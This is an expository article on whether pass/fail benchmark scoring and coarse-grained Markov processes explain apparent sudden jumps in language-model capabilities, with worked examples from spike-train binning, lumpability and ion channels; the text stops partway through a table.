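# Pass/fail scoring, coarse-grained Markov processes and sudden jumps in AI capabilities

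## Markov processes, benchmark scores and what counts as a jump

A jump in capabilities is a large rise in an AI model's score on some task after a modest increase in the model's size or training. Researchers have reported many such jumps in language models, the programs that write text by predicting it piece by piece, but they disagree about how many are real. Part of the dispute is about scoring. Many tests record only a pass or a fail for each question, and discarding detail can change how a process looks. A well-known example involves Markov processes, which are random processes where the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state. If the states are grouped and only the groups are recorded, the next group usually appears to depend on earlier groups as well as the current one. Some people suspect that the same effect explains the sudden jumps.

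Suppose five models of increasing size are given sums with ten-digit answers, and their probabilities of getting any given digit right are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The grader gives credit only when all ten digits are right. If errors in different digits are independent, the chance of credit is the tenth power of the chance per digit, or about 0.1%, 0.6%, 2.8%, 10.7% and 34.9%. On a test of 100 sums, the two smallest models would each most likely score zero. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the skill appeared around the fourth model, even though accuracy per digit rose by the same amount each time. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) use a general version of this example in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* to argue that such abilities may be a mirage. They acknowledge that digits are not really independent and treat the formula as an approximation.

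### Text generation as a Markov process

A Markov process is a random process whose next state depends only on its present state. If it moves in discrete steps, it is also called a Markov chain. The simplest useful case has two states. *On the mathematical consequences of binning spike trains* (Cessac, Le Ny and Löcherbach, 2016) uses a two-state process to describe a nerve cell, which either fires (state 1) or stays silent (state 0) in each short time step. In the paper's numerical example, the cell switches state with probability 3/4 and keeps its state with probability 1/4.

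| Present state | Next state 0 | Next state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

These four transition probabilities describe the whole process once the starting state is known. The probability of a path is the product of its steps, so from state 0 the sequence 1, 0, 0 has probability 3/4 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 9/64. In symbols, with Xₙ for the state at step n, the Markov property is

P(Xₙ₊₁ | Xₙ, Xₙ₋₁, …, X₁) = P(Xₙ₊₁ | Xₙ).

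Given the present state, earlier states do not help predict later ones, but the steps are still not independent of each other. The chance that this cell is back in its starting state after n steps is 1/2 + 1/2 × (−1/2)ⁿ, which gives 1/4 after one step, 5/8 after two and 0.5005 after ten. The distance from 1/2 halves with every step, so the influence of the starting state fades exponentially.

A language model works with tokens, pieces of text that are often shorter than a word. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule picks one, the program adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Single tokens do not form a Markov process, because the word after "of" depends on much more than "of". But a model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens that it can take into account. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ,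 2026) uses the standard method of treating the whole window of the last L tokens as the state. At each step, the oldest token drops out and a new one enters with a probability that depends only on the old window. The sequence of windows is therefore a Markov process, and generating text simulates that process, starting from the prompt.

Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, prove that any model that predicts the next token from a limited context is equivalent to a Markov chain, whatever its internal design. They illustrate this with a vocabulary of two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three, which gives 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible contexts. From 01 the process can move only to 010 or 011. The context 010 fills the window, so the first digit drops out when another is added, and the next state is 100 or 101. Each context has two successors, so the table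 of transition probabilities has 28 non-zero entries out of 196. For GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, Zekri and colleagues put the number of non-zero entries at about 10⁹⁶³², compared with about 5 × 10¹¹ tokens of training text. Nobody could write that table down, and *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) explains that it exists only implicitly, in the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.

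The result is exact but weaker than it may seem. A Markov process can still use a word that came a thousand tokens earlier, as long as the word is still in the context window and therefore part of the current state.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule that marks the finished text for each question as pass or fail. One question in the arithmetic test for GPT-3 is 556 plus 497. The right answer is 1053, so 1052 and "yellow" both fail. Coarse-graining means replacing a detailed description with one that has fewer values, so that different states look the same. A pass/fail rule is a drastic case of it.

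### Scale, loss and scores

Scale means the size of a model or of its training, measured in parameters, data or computation. These usually grow together. But Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, point out that the model Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor Gopher and took about as much computation to train, so a curve can look different depending on which measure of scale is plotted.

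Per-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct next token. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 corresponds to a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 to a loss of 0.11, so the probability is e raised to the negative of the loss. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower this loss on the training text.

The pass rate is the share of attempts or test items that the grader scores as a pass. Under exact match, the rule in the addition example, an answer scores 1 if all of it is right and 0 otherwise. By contrast, continuous metrics such as loss and the Brier score can reflect any small change in the model's probabilities. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) defines the Brier score for multiple-choice questions as the squared difference between the model's probability for each option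 and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the rest), summed over the options and averaged over the questions. Lower Brier scores are better.

Suppose a question has four options, and a model gives the correct one a probability of 0.24 and the others 0.26, 0.25 and 0.25. Its Brier score is 0.77. A slightly better model gives the correct option 0.28 and the others 0.24 each, for a Brier score of 0.69. Pass/fail scoring based only on the most probable option gives the first model 0 and the second 1.

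### Emergent abilities

Loss over a broad range of text falls so smoothly with scale that researchers fit formulas to it, known as scaling laws. Wei and colleagues cite loss curves that hold across more than seven orders of magnitude. Performance on a single task can change quickly even while the average moves slowly, because any one task is a tiny part of what a model can produce. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares broad loss to seasonal averages and single tasks to daily weather.

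Wei and colleagues (2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance. On a plot, performance stays near chance up to some threshold of scale and then rises well above chance. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) calls this the most widely used definition in the academic literature. Schaeffer and colleagues identify two properties in this definition: sharpness, where the ability seems to go from absent to present almost at once, and unpredictability, where nobody can foresee the scale at which this happens.

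Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities begins with three-digit addition by GPT-3. The pass rates below come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, and were measured with 50 worked examples in each prompt. The training computation, in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), comes from Wei and colleagues.

| Parameters | Training computation | Correct sums |
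|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.25 × 10²⁰ | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 6.41 × 10²⁰ | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 1.37 × 10²¹ | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.38 × 10²¹ | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 4.77 × 10²¹ | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 1.20 × 10²² | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 2.31 × 10²² | 8.40% |
| 175 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ | 80.4% |

Over the first six rows, model size increases more than fiftyfold, but the pass rate stays below 1%. The next doubling in size multiplies the pass rate by nine. There is no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the steepest part of the curve, from 8% to 80%, is a line between two points.

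Results on Word in Context, a vocabulary test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, provide some evidence that jumps are hard to predict. In the setting that Wei and colleagues plotted, with one worked example in the prompt, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that its design might be the cause. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general design with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance, so greater scale was enough, although GPT-3's flat curve had shown no sign that it would be. The scale at which scores begin to rise can also differ between model families. On a mixed arithmetic test, GPT-3's score began to rise at 13 billion parameters, while that of Google's LaMDA did so only at 68 billion.

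Wei and colleagues themselves wrote that exact match "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". On six tasks, they found that LaMDA's loss was already improving at model sizes where its scores were still near chance. They did not think scoring fully explained the jumps, partly because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tasks, which don't require a long answer.

### Three meanings of "jump"

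People use the word for at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The mildest kind of jump is a steep but smooth curve. In the ten-digit example, the pass rate more than triples as the chance per digit goes from 0.8 to 0.9, but it passes through every value in between and is 19.7% at 0.85. How steep such a curve looks also depends on the horizontal axis. Plots of scale usually use a logarithmic axis, so the stretch from 13 to 175 billion parameters is about as wide as the stretch from 1 to 13 billion.

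At a literal discontinuity, the value changes from one level to another without passing through the levels between, however small the change in input. The grade on the single multiple-choice question above is discontinuous because it changes from 0 to 1 as soon as the correct option overtakes its nearest rival. A finite set of models cannot establish that a curve drawn against scale is discontinuous, so the gap in the GPT-3 table is compatible with either a discontinuity or a continuous change.

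A phase transition, in the strict sense used in statistical physics, is a discontinuity or other singularity that appears only as the number of units in a system goes to infinity. Boiling water is a familiar example, because a kettle holds so many molecules that the infinite limit describes it very well. In a small cluster of molecules, the same change is spread over a range of temperatures. In practice, according to Cessac and colleagues, researchers study systems of increasing size and extrapolate. Cessac and colleagues also distinguish first-order transitions, which are abrupt, from second-order transitions, or critical points, where correlations fade as a power of distance. This is far slower than the exponential fading of the two-state process above, so unusually long memory in a record can look like a sign of a phase transition.

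Wei and colleagues call emergence a phase transition, by which they mean "a dramatic change in overall behavior" that no one would have predicted from smaller systems. This is a looser sense of the term, which doesn't involve an infinite limit. A strict claim would have to name two separate quantities, one that goes to infinity and one that is varied to cross the transition. For water, these are the number of molecules and the temperature. In a plot of test scores against parameters, the parameter count has to serve as both. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), which looks for transitions inside models, accepts that an S-shaped performance curve is not enough to show one. Berti and colleagues go further and argue that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence as the physicist Philip Anderson described it in 1972, with new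 properties appearing at each level of complexity.

### Position, training step and scale

A change also has to happen along one of three axes. The first is the position of a token within a single answer. These positions are the steps of the Markov process, and the Markov property applies to them. The second is the training step. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and a score can rise sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Ganguli and colleagues note that researchers have seen this on small algorithmic tasks and named it "grokking". *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* also uses checkpoints.

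The remaining axis is scale, which Wei and colleagues use in their definition. Each point on a scaling curve is a separate model with its own parameters, and therefore its own table of transition probabilities. For example, the 13-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 are two different Markov processes.

### The argument from coarse-graining

With these terms in place, the suspicion about sudden jumps can take the form of an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

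1. Coarse-graining a Markov process creates spurious memory.
2. Spurious memory can pass for a phase transition.
3. A benchmark coarse-grains a Markov process.
4. Therefore jumps in benchmark scores are spurious.

The first two premises come from work on nerve cells. Experimenters often cut a recording into windows of 5 to 20 milliseconds and note only whether a cell fired at least once in each window, a form of coarse-graining known as binning. Cessac and colleagues proved that if the original recording is a Markov process, the binned one is in general no longer Markov, and no fixed number of past windows always suffices to predict the next. They state the second premise more cautiously, warning that binning could in some cases produce long-range correlations that researchers might mistake for a phase transition. The third premise combines the result of Zekri and colleagues with the fact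 that a grader maps many texts to one score. The conclusion follows only if "coarse-graining" means the same operation in premises 1 and 3 and the "jumps" in the conclusion are the kind of phenomenon premise 2 describes.

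## How grouping states or time steps destroys the Markov property

The first premise of that argument is that coarse-graining a Markov process creates spurious memory. This is true for most processes and most groupings, and a short test from the study of lumping identifies the exceptions. Lumping means merging the states of a process into groups and recording only the group at each step.

### When a grouped record stays Markov

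John Kemeny and Laurie Snell gave the test in their 1960 textbook *Finite Markov Chains*. Every state in a group must have the same total probability of moving to each other group. In symbols, for any two groups A and B, the sum

P(x → B) = Σ P(x → y), over all states y in B,

must have the same value for every state x in A. If it does, these common values are the transition probabilities between groups, and the record of groups is a Markov process wherever the original process starts.

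*Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (Atay, Banisch and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the condition with the Land of Oz weather example from Kemeny and Snell's book.

| Today | Sun tomorrow | Rain tomorrow | Snow tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Rain | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Snow | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Suppose a diarist in Oz records only "nice" for sun and "bad" for rain or snow. A nice day is always followed by a bad one. Rain and snow are each followed by sun with probability 1/4 and by more bad weather with probability 3/4, so the condition holds and the diary is a Markov process. Knowing whether today's bad weather was rain or snow would help the diarist predict which kind of bad weather comes next, but not whether tomorrow will be nice.

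A second diarist writes down only "snow" or "no snow", which puts sun and rain in the same group. This grouping fails the condition, because snow follows sun with probability 1/2 and rain with probability 1/4. In a Markov record, the chance of snow tomorrow would be the same after any snowless day, but here it depends on how many snowless days have passed since the last snow. On the first snowless day, sun and rain are equally likely, so the chance of snow the next day is the average of 1/2 and 1/4, or 0.375. Oz never has two sunny days in a row, so a second snowless day is four times as likely to be rainy as sunny, and the chance of snow the day after drops to 0.300. It is 0.321 after a third snowless day and settles at 0.317 in a long snowless spell.

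When the Kemeny-Snell condition fails, the record is non-Markov for at least some starting distributions, as Chakraborty (2026) explains in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*. It may still be Markov for others, which mathematicians call weak lumpability. In 1958 Burke and Rosenblatt proved that if a process is in a steady state and reversible, meaning that each transition happens as often as its opposite, the record is Markov only if the Kemeny-Snell condition holds. *Weak lumping of left-invariant random walks on left cosets of finite groups* (2024) restates their theorem. The weather in Oz is reversible, because in the long run each of the six changes of weather, such as sun to rain or rain to sun, happens on 10% of days. The second diary therefore cannot be Markov in the steady state.

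Symmetry is one way to satisfy the condition. Swapping the labels "rain" and "snow" leaves the weather table unchanged, and Atay and colleagues prove that any grouping built on such a symmetry gives a Markov record. In one of their models, the symmetry is only partial. Each of 100 agents holds one of two opinions, and at each step one agent copies or contradicts another. The agents belong to two communities of 50 and interact more often within their own community. The total number who hold the first opinion is not a Markov process, because a total of 50 can mean that both communities are evenly split or that one holds the first opinion and the other holds the second. Keeping a separate count for each community restores the Markov property. That record has 51 × 51 = 2,601 possible values, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ states in the full model.

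Without a symmetry of this kind, finite memory is rare. A process is Markov of order k if the last k symbols predict the next one as well as the full history does. *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability* (Geiger and Temmel, 2012) cites a result by Gurvits and Ledoux that, for any finite k, groupings with this property are "nowhere dense" among all possible ones. Roughly, an arbitrarily small change to the transition probabilities can destroy the property, and further small changes will not restore it.

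### Where the memory comes from

The second diarist cannot see whether a snowless day was sunny or rainy, but earlier entries contain clues. In general, the probability of the next group is an average over the states that the process might be in:

P(next group is B | record) = Σ P(x | record) × P(x → B), over all states x in the present group.

*Towards Markov-State Holography* (Zhao, Makarov and Godec, 2025) uses a version of this formula to look for hidden states in experimental data. If the Kemeny-Snell condition holds, P(x → B) is the same for every x in the group, so the weights P(x | record) make no difference. Otherwise the forecast depends on the weights, which differ with the past. The formula also limits this effect, so the second diarist's forecast for snow after a snowless day always stays between 1/4, the value for rain, and 1/2, the value for sun.

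Atay and colleagues express the same idea in terms of information. Once the present group is known, earlier groups add no more information about the next group than the exact present state would. If the exact state would add none, the sequence of groups is Markov. Strasberg and Esposito (2018), in *Non-Markovianity and negative entropy production rates*, point out that the process at the level of groups also depends on how the initial probability is spread over the states inside each group. Two experiments can therefore start in the same group and follow different statistics.

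Sometimes only a fixed number of past symbols help predict the next one. Geiger and Temmel give an example with four states in two groups, A and B. Of the two states in A, the first never leads to B and the second leads there half the time. When the process stays within A, it lands on the first state with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4, whichever of them it came from. When it arrives from B, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The chance of moving to B is therefore 0.2 after the symbols A, A and 0.1 after B, A. Earlier symbols don't change either number, so the record has a memory of exactly two symbols.

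In another example, no fixed number of past symbols is enough for the forecast. Two states in the same group can each repeat, with different probabilities, and they also differ in how likely they are to lead out of the group. A long run of the same symbol might come from a long stay in either state. The observer cannot be sure which, so what came before the run can still affect the forecast.

### Grouping time steps

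Binning merges time steps instead of states, but it is a form of lumping if each window is treated as a single state. The nerve cell from the earlier example switches between silence (0) and firing (1) with probability 3/4 at each step. Cutting its record into windows of two steps gives four possible windows: 00, 01, 10 and 11. These windows form a Markov process, because the next window depends only on the last step of the present one. The binning rule of Cessac and colleagues labels a window 1 if it contains any spike and 0 otherwise, so it merges 01, 10 and 11 and leaves 00 by itself.

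The binned record fails the Kemeny-Snell test for the Markov property because the merged states 10, 01 and 11 do not all have the same probability of being followed by an empty window, which requires two silent steps. After 10, which ends in silence, this probability is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. After 01 or 11, which end with a spike, it is 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16. The record would pass the test if the cell switched with probability 1/2, but then each step would be independent of the one before.

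Cessac and colleagues prove two results for any finite number of cells, assuming that the original process gives every pattern of firing a positive probability at each step. The first is that if a window is at least as long as the memory of the original process, the probability of the next symbol depends only on the record back to the last empty window, meaning one in which no cell fired. An empty window can come from only one sequence of events, so it determines the exact state and makes everything before it irrelevant. For one cell, a 1 could come from any of three sequences with two-step windows and any of 1,023 with ten-step windows, so it leaves the state uncertain.

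The memory is unbounded because a run of windows with spikes can have any length. But empty windows, which reset the memory, will almost surely keep occurring, so only a finite stretch of any actual past matters. Cessac and colleagues call such a record a variable length Markov chain. More cells or longer windows make the resets rarer. The cell in the example leaves one two-step window in eight empty, but ten such cells firing independently would all be silent in only about one window in a billion.

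The second result is that the influence of old windows fades exponentially. If two pasts agree on the last k windows, the probabilities they imply for the next symbol differ by at most a constant times e⁻ᵅᵏ, where α is positive. But α depends on the number of cells, and Cessac and colleagues cannot rule out that it shrinks to zero as that number goes to infinity. This is why they worry about spurious phase transitions.

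### The two-step example in numbers

In this example, the probabilities for the next window depend on whether the cell was silent or firing in the last step of the present window, which the grouping hides. The table gives the probability of each possible next window in both cases.

| Last step of present window | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 1/16 | 3/16 | 9/16 | 3/16 |
| Firing | 3/16 | 9/16 | 3/16 | 1/16 |

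Suppose the observer sees an empty window and then a 1. The cell was certainly silent at the end of the empty window, so the first row applies. The 1 rules out 00. Of the remaining windows, 10 ends in silence and has probability 9/16, while 01 and 11 end with a spike and have combined probability 6/16. The probability that the cell is now silent is therefore 9/(9 + 6) = 0.6, and the probability that the next window is empty is 0.6 × 1/16 + 0.4 × 3/16 = 0.1125.

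If that window also turns out to be a 1, the observer has to update the odds with both rows, because the cell may have been in either state. When the odds of silence before a window are r to 1 and the window scores a 1, the new odds are

(9r + 3) to (6r + 10).

The 9 and the 6 come from the first row, and the 3 and the 10 from the second. For odds of 9 to 6, or r = 1.5, the formula gives odds of 16.5 to 19, which means a 0.465 probability of silence and a 0.1294 chance of an empty window. Repeating this step gives the rest of the table.

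| Record since the last empty window | Probability that the cell is now silent | Probability that the next window is empty | Distance from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.0767 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.1125 | 0.0267 |
| 1, 1 | 0.465 | 0.1294 | 0.0098 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.416 | 0.1356 | 0.0037 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.397 | 0.1379 | 0.0014 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.390 | 0.1387 | 0.0005 |
| Endless run of 1s | 0.386 | 0.1392 | 0 |

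The bottom row comes from the odds r that the update leaves unchanged, which satisfy 6r² + r − 3 = 0, so r ≈ 0.629. Each further 1 multiplies the distance from the limit by a factor that soon settles at about 0.38, the ratio of the update's two eigenvalues, (19 − √73)/2 ≈ 5.23 and (19 + √73)/2 ≈ 13.77. The preprint by Cessac and colleagues gives different decimals for this chain, including 0.0888 instead of the correct 0.1125, but their conclusion that the record is not Markov does not depend on them.

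Each row of the table differs from the next, so no fixed number of past windows is always enough. In practice, the differences soon become too small to measure. After ten 1s in a row, the probability of an empty window is within about four millionths of its limit. An experimenter would need to observe billions of such runs to detect a gap that small.

### Unbounded memory and long-range dependence

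The binned record has unbounded memory because the best prediction can depend on windows arbitrarily far in the past, even if their influence is weak. But it does not have long-range dependence, in which correlations decay as a power law over time.

In the example, the correlation between the symbols of neighbouring windows is −1/14, or about −0.071. It is negative because an empty window makes the next window less likely to be empty. Each further window divides the correlation by four, so at a distance of ten windows it is about −0.0000003. If the correlation were instead divided by the square root of the distance, it would be about −0.023 at ten windows.

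The factor of 1/4 for correlations differs from the 0.38 in the previous calculation because the 0.38 describes how much an old window still matters to an observer who has seen only 1s since then. A correlation averages over everything that might have happened in the windows in between, including empty windows that removed any dependence on earlier windows.

*Tractable Model for Tunable Non-Markovian Dynamics* (Leighton and Lynn, 2025) describes a model in which the difference between memory and correlation is even clearer. The model generates a sequence of +1s and −1s. For each new symbol, it picks a past symbol at random, with probability ρ(k) for the one k steps back, then copies it with probability α and otherwise produces the opposite symbol. Suppose the model always picks the symbol ten steps back and α is 0.9. Correlations are then zero at distances 1 to 9, 0.8 at distance 10 and 0.64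 at distance 20. Yet the symbol twenty steps back adds nothing to a forecast once the last ten are known.

Conversely, a process can have infinite memory but exponentially decaying correlations. If ρ(k) halves with every step into the past, each symbol can depend directly on all earlier ones. With α still at 0.9, correlations are multiplied by 0.9 with each step, so they decay much more slowly than the direct influence. Leighton and Lynn conclude that correlations can give a qualitatively wrong picture of how a process depends on its past.

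### Why correlations in a finite chain fade exponentially

Consider a Markov chain with m states that is irreducible, meaning that it can get from any state to any other, and aperiodic, meaning that its returns to a state are not restricted to multiples of some number greater than one. The Perron-Frobenius theorem says that the largest eigenvalue of its table of transition probabilities is exactly 1 and that all others are smaller in size. Give each state a number, for example 1 if it belongs to a certain group and 0 if it does not. In the steady state, the covariance (the correlation before rescaling) between two of these numbers n steps apart is

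C(n) = c₂λ₂ⁿ + c₃λ₃ⁿ + … + cₘλₘⁿ.

The λs are the eigenvalues other than 1, and the cs depend on how the states are numbered. Some tables of transition probabilities also require factors that grow as a power of n, but the exponential decay eventually outweighs them. Because a grouped record is one way of numbering the states, the formula covers every possible lumping. Grouping changes the weights c and may set some to zero, but it cannot introduce a slower decay than the original process had. In *Manifestations of Projection-Induced Memory*, Lapolla and Godec derive the corresponding sum of exponentials for continuous-time processes.

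The nerve cell's transition matrix has only two eigenvalues, 1 and −1/2. A window lasts two steps, so correlations between windows are multiplied by (−1/2)² = 1/4 with each additional window, as in the calculation above. The gap between 1 and the next largest eigenvalue determines how fast correlations decay. With a second eigenvalue of 0.999, a correlation would take almost 700 steps to halve. An observer with a short record might easily mistake such slow decay for long-range dependence, but it is still exponential.

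A similar result applies to forecasts made from grouped data. A common shortcut is to treat the data as if it were Markov, using a single table of average transition probabilities between groups. *Bounding the Coarse Graining Error in Hidden Markov Dynamics* (Andrieux, 2011) compares this forecast with the true distribution n steps ahead. The error can grow at first, but it cannot exceed a bound proportional to σⁿ, where σ depends on the original chain and is below 1 if, for example, every state can lead directly to every other. When σ is below 1, the shortcut works for the distant future, when the forecast and the true distribution have settled on the same long-run averages, but it can be wrong before then.

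A power law, by contrast, has no single rate of decay. To build one from exponentials, take a term that fades over 1 step, another that fades over 4 steps with half the weight, another that fades over 16 steps with a quarter of the weight, and so on without end:

f(t) = e⁻ᵗ + ½ e^(−t/4) + ¼ e^(−t/16) + …

Replacing t by 4t turns each term after the first into half of the one before it, so f(4t) = ½ f(t) + e⁻⁴ᵗ. The last term soon becomes negligible. After that, f halves whenever t quadruples, so it decays as 1/√t, apart from a slight ripple. If the sum has finitely many terms, the power law ends at the longest time scale. Beyond it, only one exponential is left, which decays faster than any power of t.

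A power law that continues forever therefore needs infinitely many time scales, and a finite chain has at most one for each eigenvalue other than 1. But ten terms of this series have time scales from 1 to 262,144 steps, so a chain with only a few hidden states can look like a power law over the whole length of a recording.

### The dispute over ion channels

This ambiguity was central to a long argument in biophysics. An ion channel is a protein pore in a cell membrane that opens and closes at random. Experimenters can measure the current through a single channel, which shows when it is open or closed. The protein may have several closed shapes or several open ones, and the current does not show which of these it is in. If the shapes change as a Markov process, the record of openings and closings is a lumping of that process.

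The review *The fractal brain* describes a heated debate in the late 1980s and early 1990s about how to model such records. One side used Markov models, the simplest of which has one open and one closed state. The other preferred fractal models, which have no characteristic time scale. Much of the evidence consisted of dwell times, the lengths of individual openings and closings. With a single closed state, closed times would follow one exponential curve. The review reports that the best-fitting Markov models used between 2 and 11 closed states, each of which can add another exponential. Over the range that an experiment covers, a sum of that many exponentials can be nearly identical to a power law, so a good fit with either curve does not show whether the process is finite Markov or fractal.

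The order of the dwell times gives extra information. If a channel had many closed states but only one open state, each opening would reveal its exact state, just as an empty window does for the binned nerve cell. What happened before the opening would then have no effect on what followed, so the length of an opening would not help predict the length of the next closing. A correlation between the two lengths therefore requires at least two open and two closed states. Wawrzkiewicz, Pawelek and colleagues (2012), in *On the simple random-walk models of ion-channel gate dynamics*, complain that many models reproduce the distribution of dwell times but fail to explain the long-term correlations between neighbouring openings and closings. They propose two random-walk models of potassium channels that describe the observed memory "quite well".

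*New Diagnostic Tool for Ion Channel Activity Hidden Behind the Dwell-Time Correlations* accepts that dwell times are correlated but notes that ordinary Markov models can account for this if they have many states and loops in the network of possible transitions. *Differences in Gating Dynamics of BK Channels in Cellular and Mitochondrial Membranes* describes two reports of correlations that persist over long stretches of a recording. In both, the effect was stronger in closed states than in open ones. Both used detrended fluctuation analysis, which removes local trends from a record and measures how the remaining fluctuations grow with the length of the stretch examined. Faster growth than in an uncorrelated record indicates persistence. But every such measurement covers a limited range of lengths, and a Markov process with well-spaced time scales could produce the same growth over that range.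 The findings are good evidence against a two-state model and for many time scales, but they cannot show that there are infinitely many.

### Tests for hidden states

Dwell times are also a common test of whether a record is Markov. In a Markov process that jumps between states in continuous time, the dwell time in each state is exponentially distributed, so any other distribution shows that the process has memory. Zhao and colleagues warn that exponential dwell times do not prove a process is Markov, because it is easy to construct processes with memory whose dwell times are perfectly exponential.

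Another common test checks whether the two-step transition probabilities match those obtained by applying the one-step probabilities twice, as the Chapman-Kolmogorov equation requires. Lapolla and Godec point out that a process can pass this test without being Markov. These tests also evaluate the record as a whole, so they can't be used to identify which transitions involve hidden states.

Zhao and colleagues test for the Markov property using its definition. They pick two observed states, j and i. For every sequence of k observations that precedes j, they estimate the probability that i comes next, then plot the estimates in a histogram, weighted by how often each sequence occurs. If the record is Markov, the histogram has a single bar for every k. If it has several peaks that change with k, the transition from j to i involves hidden paths.

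In the example of the binned nerve cell, j is a window that scores 1 and i is an empty window. When k is 1, there are two bars, one at 0.1125 for cases in which the window before j was empty and one at 0.1372 for cases in which it was not. When k is 2, the first bar stays at 0.1125 and the second splits into bars at 0.1294 and 0.1385. About 15,000 windows of data would be enough to separate the first two bars by three standard errors. Later splits are smaller and need much more data.

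Short recordings spread the bars out even for a Markov process, because each estimate is noisy. Zhao and colleagues note that this noise should scatter the estimates around one value, while hidden states produce distinct peaks. The peaks must lie between the lowest and highest transition probabilities of the hidden states, so their positions also give information about those probabilities.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that the histograms converge exponentially as k grows, provided that at least one observed state corresponds to a single hidden state. Once such a state occurs, earlier observations no longer help predict what follows, as with an empty window. They tested the method on a simulated network of seven states, which they grouped into three. The histograms stopped changing noticeably after five steps of history, sooner than the theoretical bound required. Finding out which observed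 states correspond to a single hidden state is harder. One recording cannot cover every possible past and future, so they describe their check as more reliable than earlier ones but not definitive.

Another approach measures how much each additional step of history improves predictions. Leighton and Lynn define this as the drop in uncertainty about the next symbol, in bits, when an observer who already knows the last k − 1 symbols also learns the one before them. For a process of order N, the drop is zero for every k above N. For the binned nerve cell, the drop is tiny but never reaches zero. Without any knowledge of the past, the uncertainty about a window is 0.544 bits. Knowing the previous window reduces it by 0.0043 bits, and knowing the one before that reduces it by another 0.0004. The record is not Markov, but a Markov model would predict the next window almost as well as the best possible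 model.

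## What pass/fail scoring does to a smooth improvement

The third premise of the argument from coarse-graining is that a benchmark replaces a detailed process with a few outcomes. This is often called binary scoring, a term that covers several operations. An evaluator may average passes and fails, require every part of an answer to be right, compare a graded quantity with a threshold, take only the model's most likely answer, or declare a benchmark solved once its score reaches a cut-off. Averaging does not distort the curve, a cut-off on the final score creates an actual discontinuity, and the other operations change how steep the curve is.

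### Averaging passes and fails

If a model passes a question with probability p, and a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, its expected average score over many attempts is p. When questions have different pass probabilities, the expected score is the mean of those probabilities, so 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 give an expected score of 0.5. A single mark contains very little information about p, but the average does not distort it, so if p rises in a straight line, the expected score does too.

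Pass/fail scores are noisy. For n independent questions and an expected score of P, the standard error is at most √(P(1 − P)/n). With an expected score of 30% on 200 questions, this bound is 3.2 percentage points, and halving it takes four times as many questions.

### Requiring every part to be right

The earlier example of sums with ten-digit answers follows a general rule. If an answer has L parts, each right with probability p, and errors are independent, the pass rate under exact match is p to the power L.

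| Probability that one part is right | 1 part | 10 parts | 100 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80% | 10.7% | 0.00000002% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 34.9% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% |

Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 9 percentage points to the score for one-part answers and more than 55 points for ten-part answers. For 100-part answers, the same improvement raises the score from almost zero to more than a third.

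The curve of pass rate against accuracy per part, p, therefore gets steeper as answers get longer. To take the pass rate from 10% to 90%, p has to rise from 0.1 to 0.9 when there is one part, from 0.794 to 0.990 when there are ten, and from 0.977 to 0.999 when there are a hundred. If the pass rate is plotted against scale instead, the steepness also depends on how quickly p approaches 1 as models grow.

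### Comparing a score with a threshold

Sometimes a pass means that a graded quantity has reached a threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues, for example, counted a reconstructed image as a success if its squared error was below a chosen value. A graded quantity that isn't observed directly is called a latent score. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) writes the pass rate as P(Z > τ), where Z is the latent score and τ is the threshold. If Z varies at random and its distribution shifts smoothly as models improve, the pass rate normally changes smoothly too, but how steeply depends on the spread of Z.

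Suppose a model passes a question when its ability plus some random noise exceeds the question's difficulty. If noise and difficulty both follow normal distributions, the pass rate is

Φ((ability − mean difficulty) / s), with s = √(noise² + difficulty²).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the two terms under the root are the variances of the noise and of the difficulties. The table shows the effect of raising ability by one unit, from 0.5 below the mean difficulty to 0.5 above it.

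| Total spread s | Pass rate before | Pass rate after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 60% |
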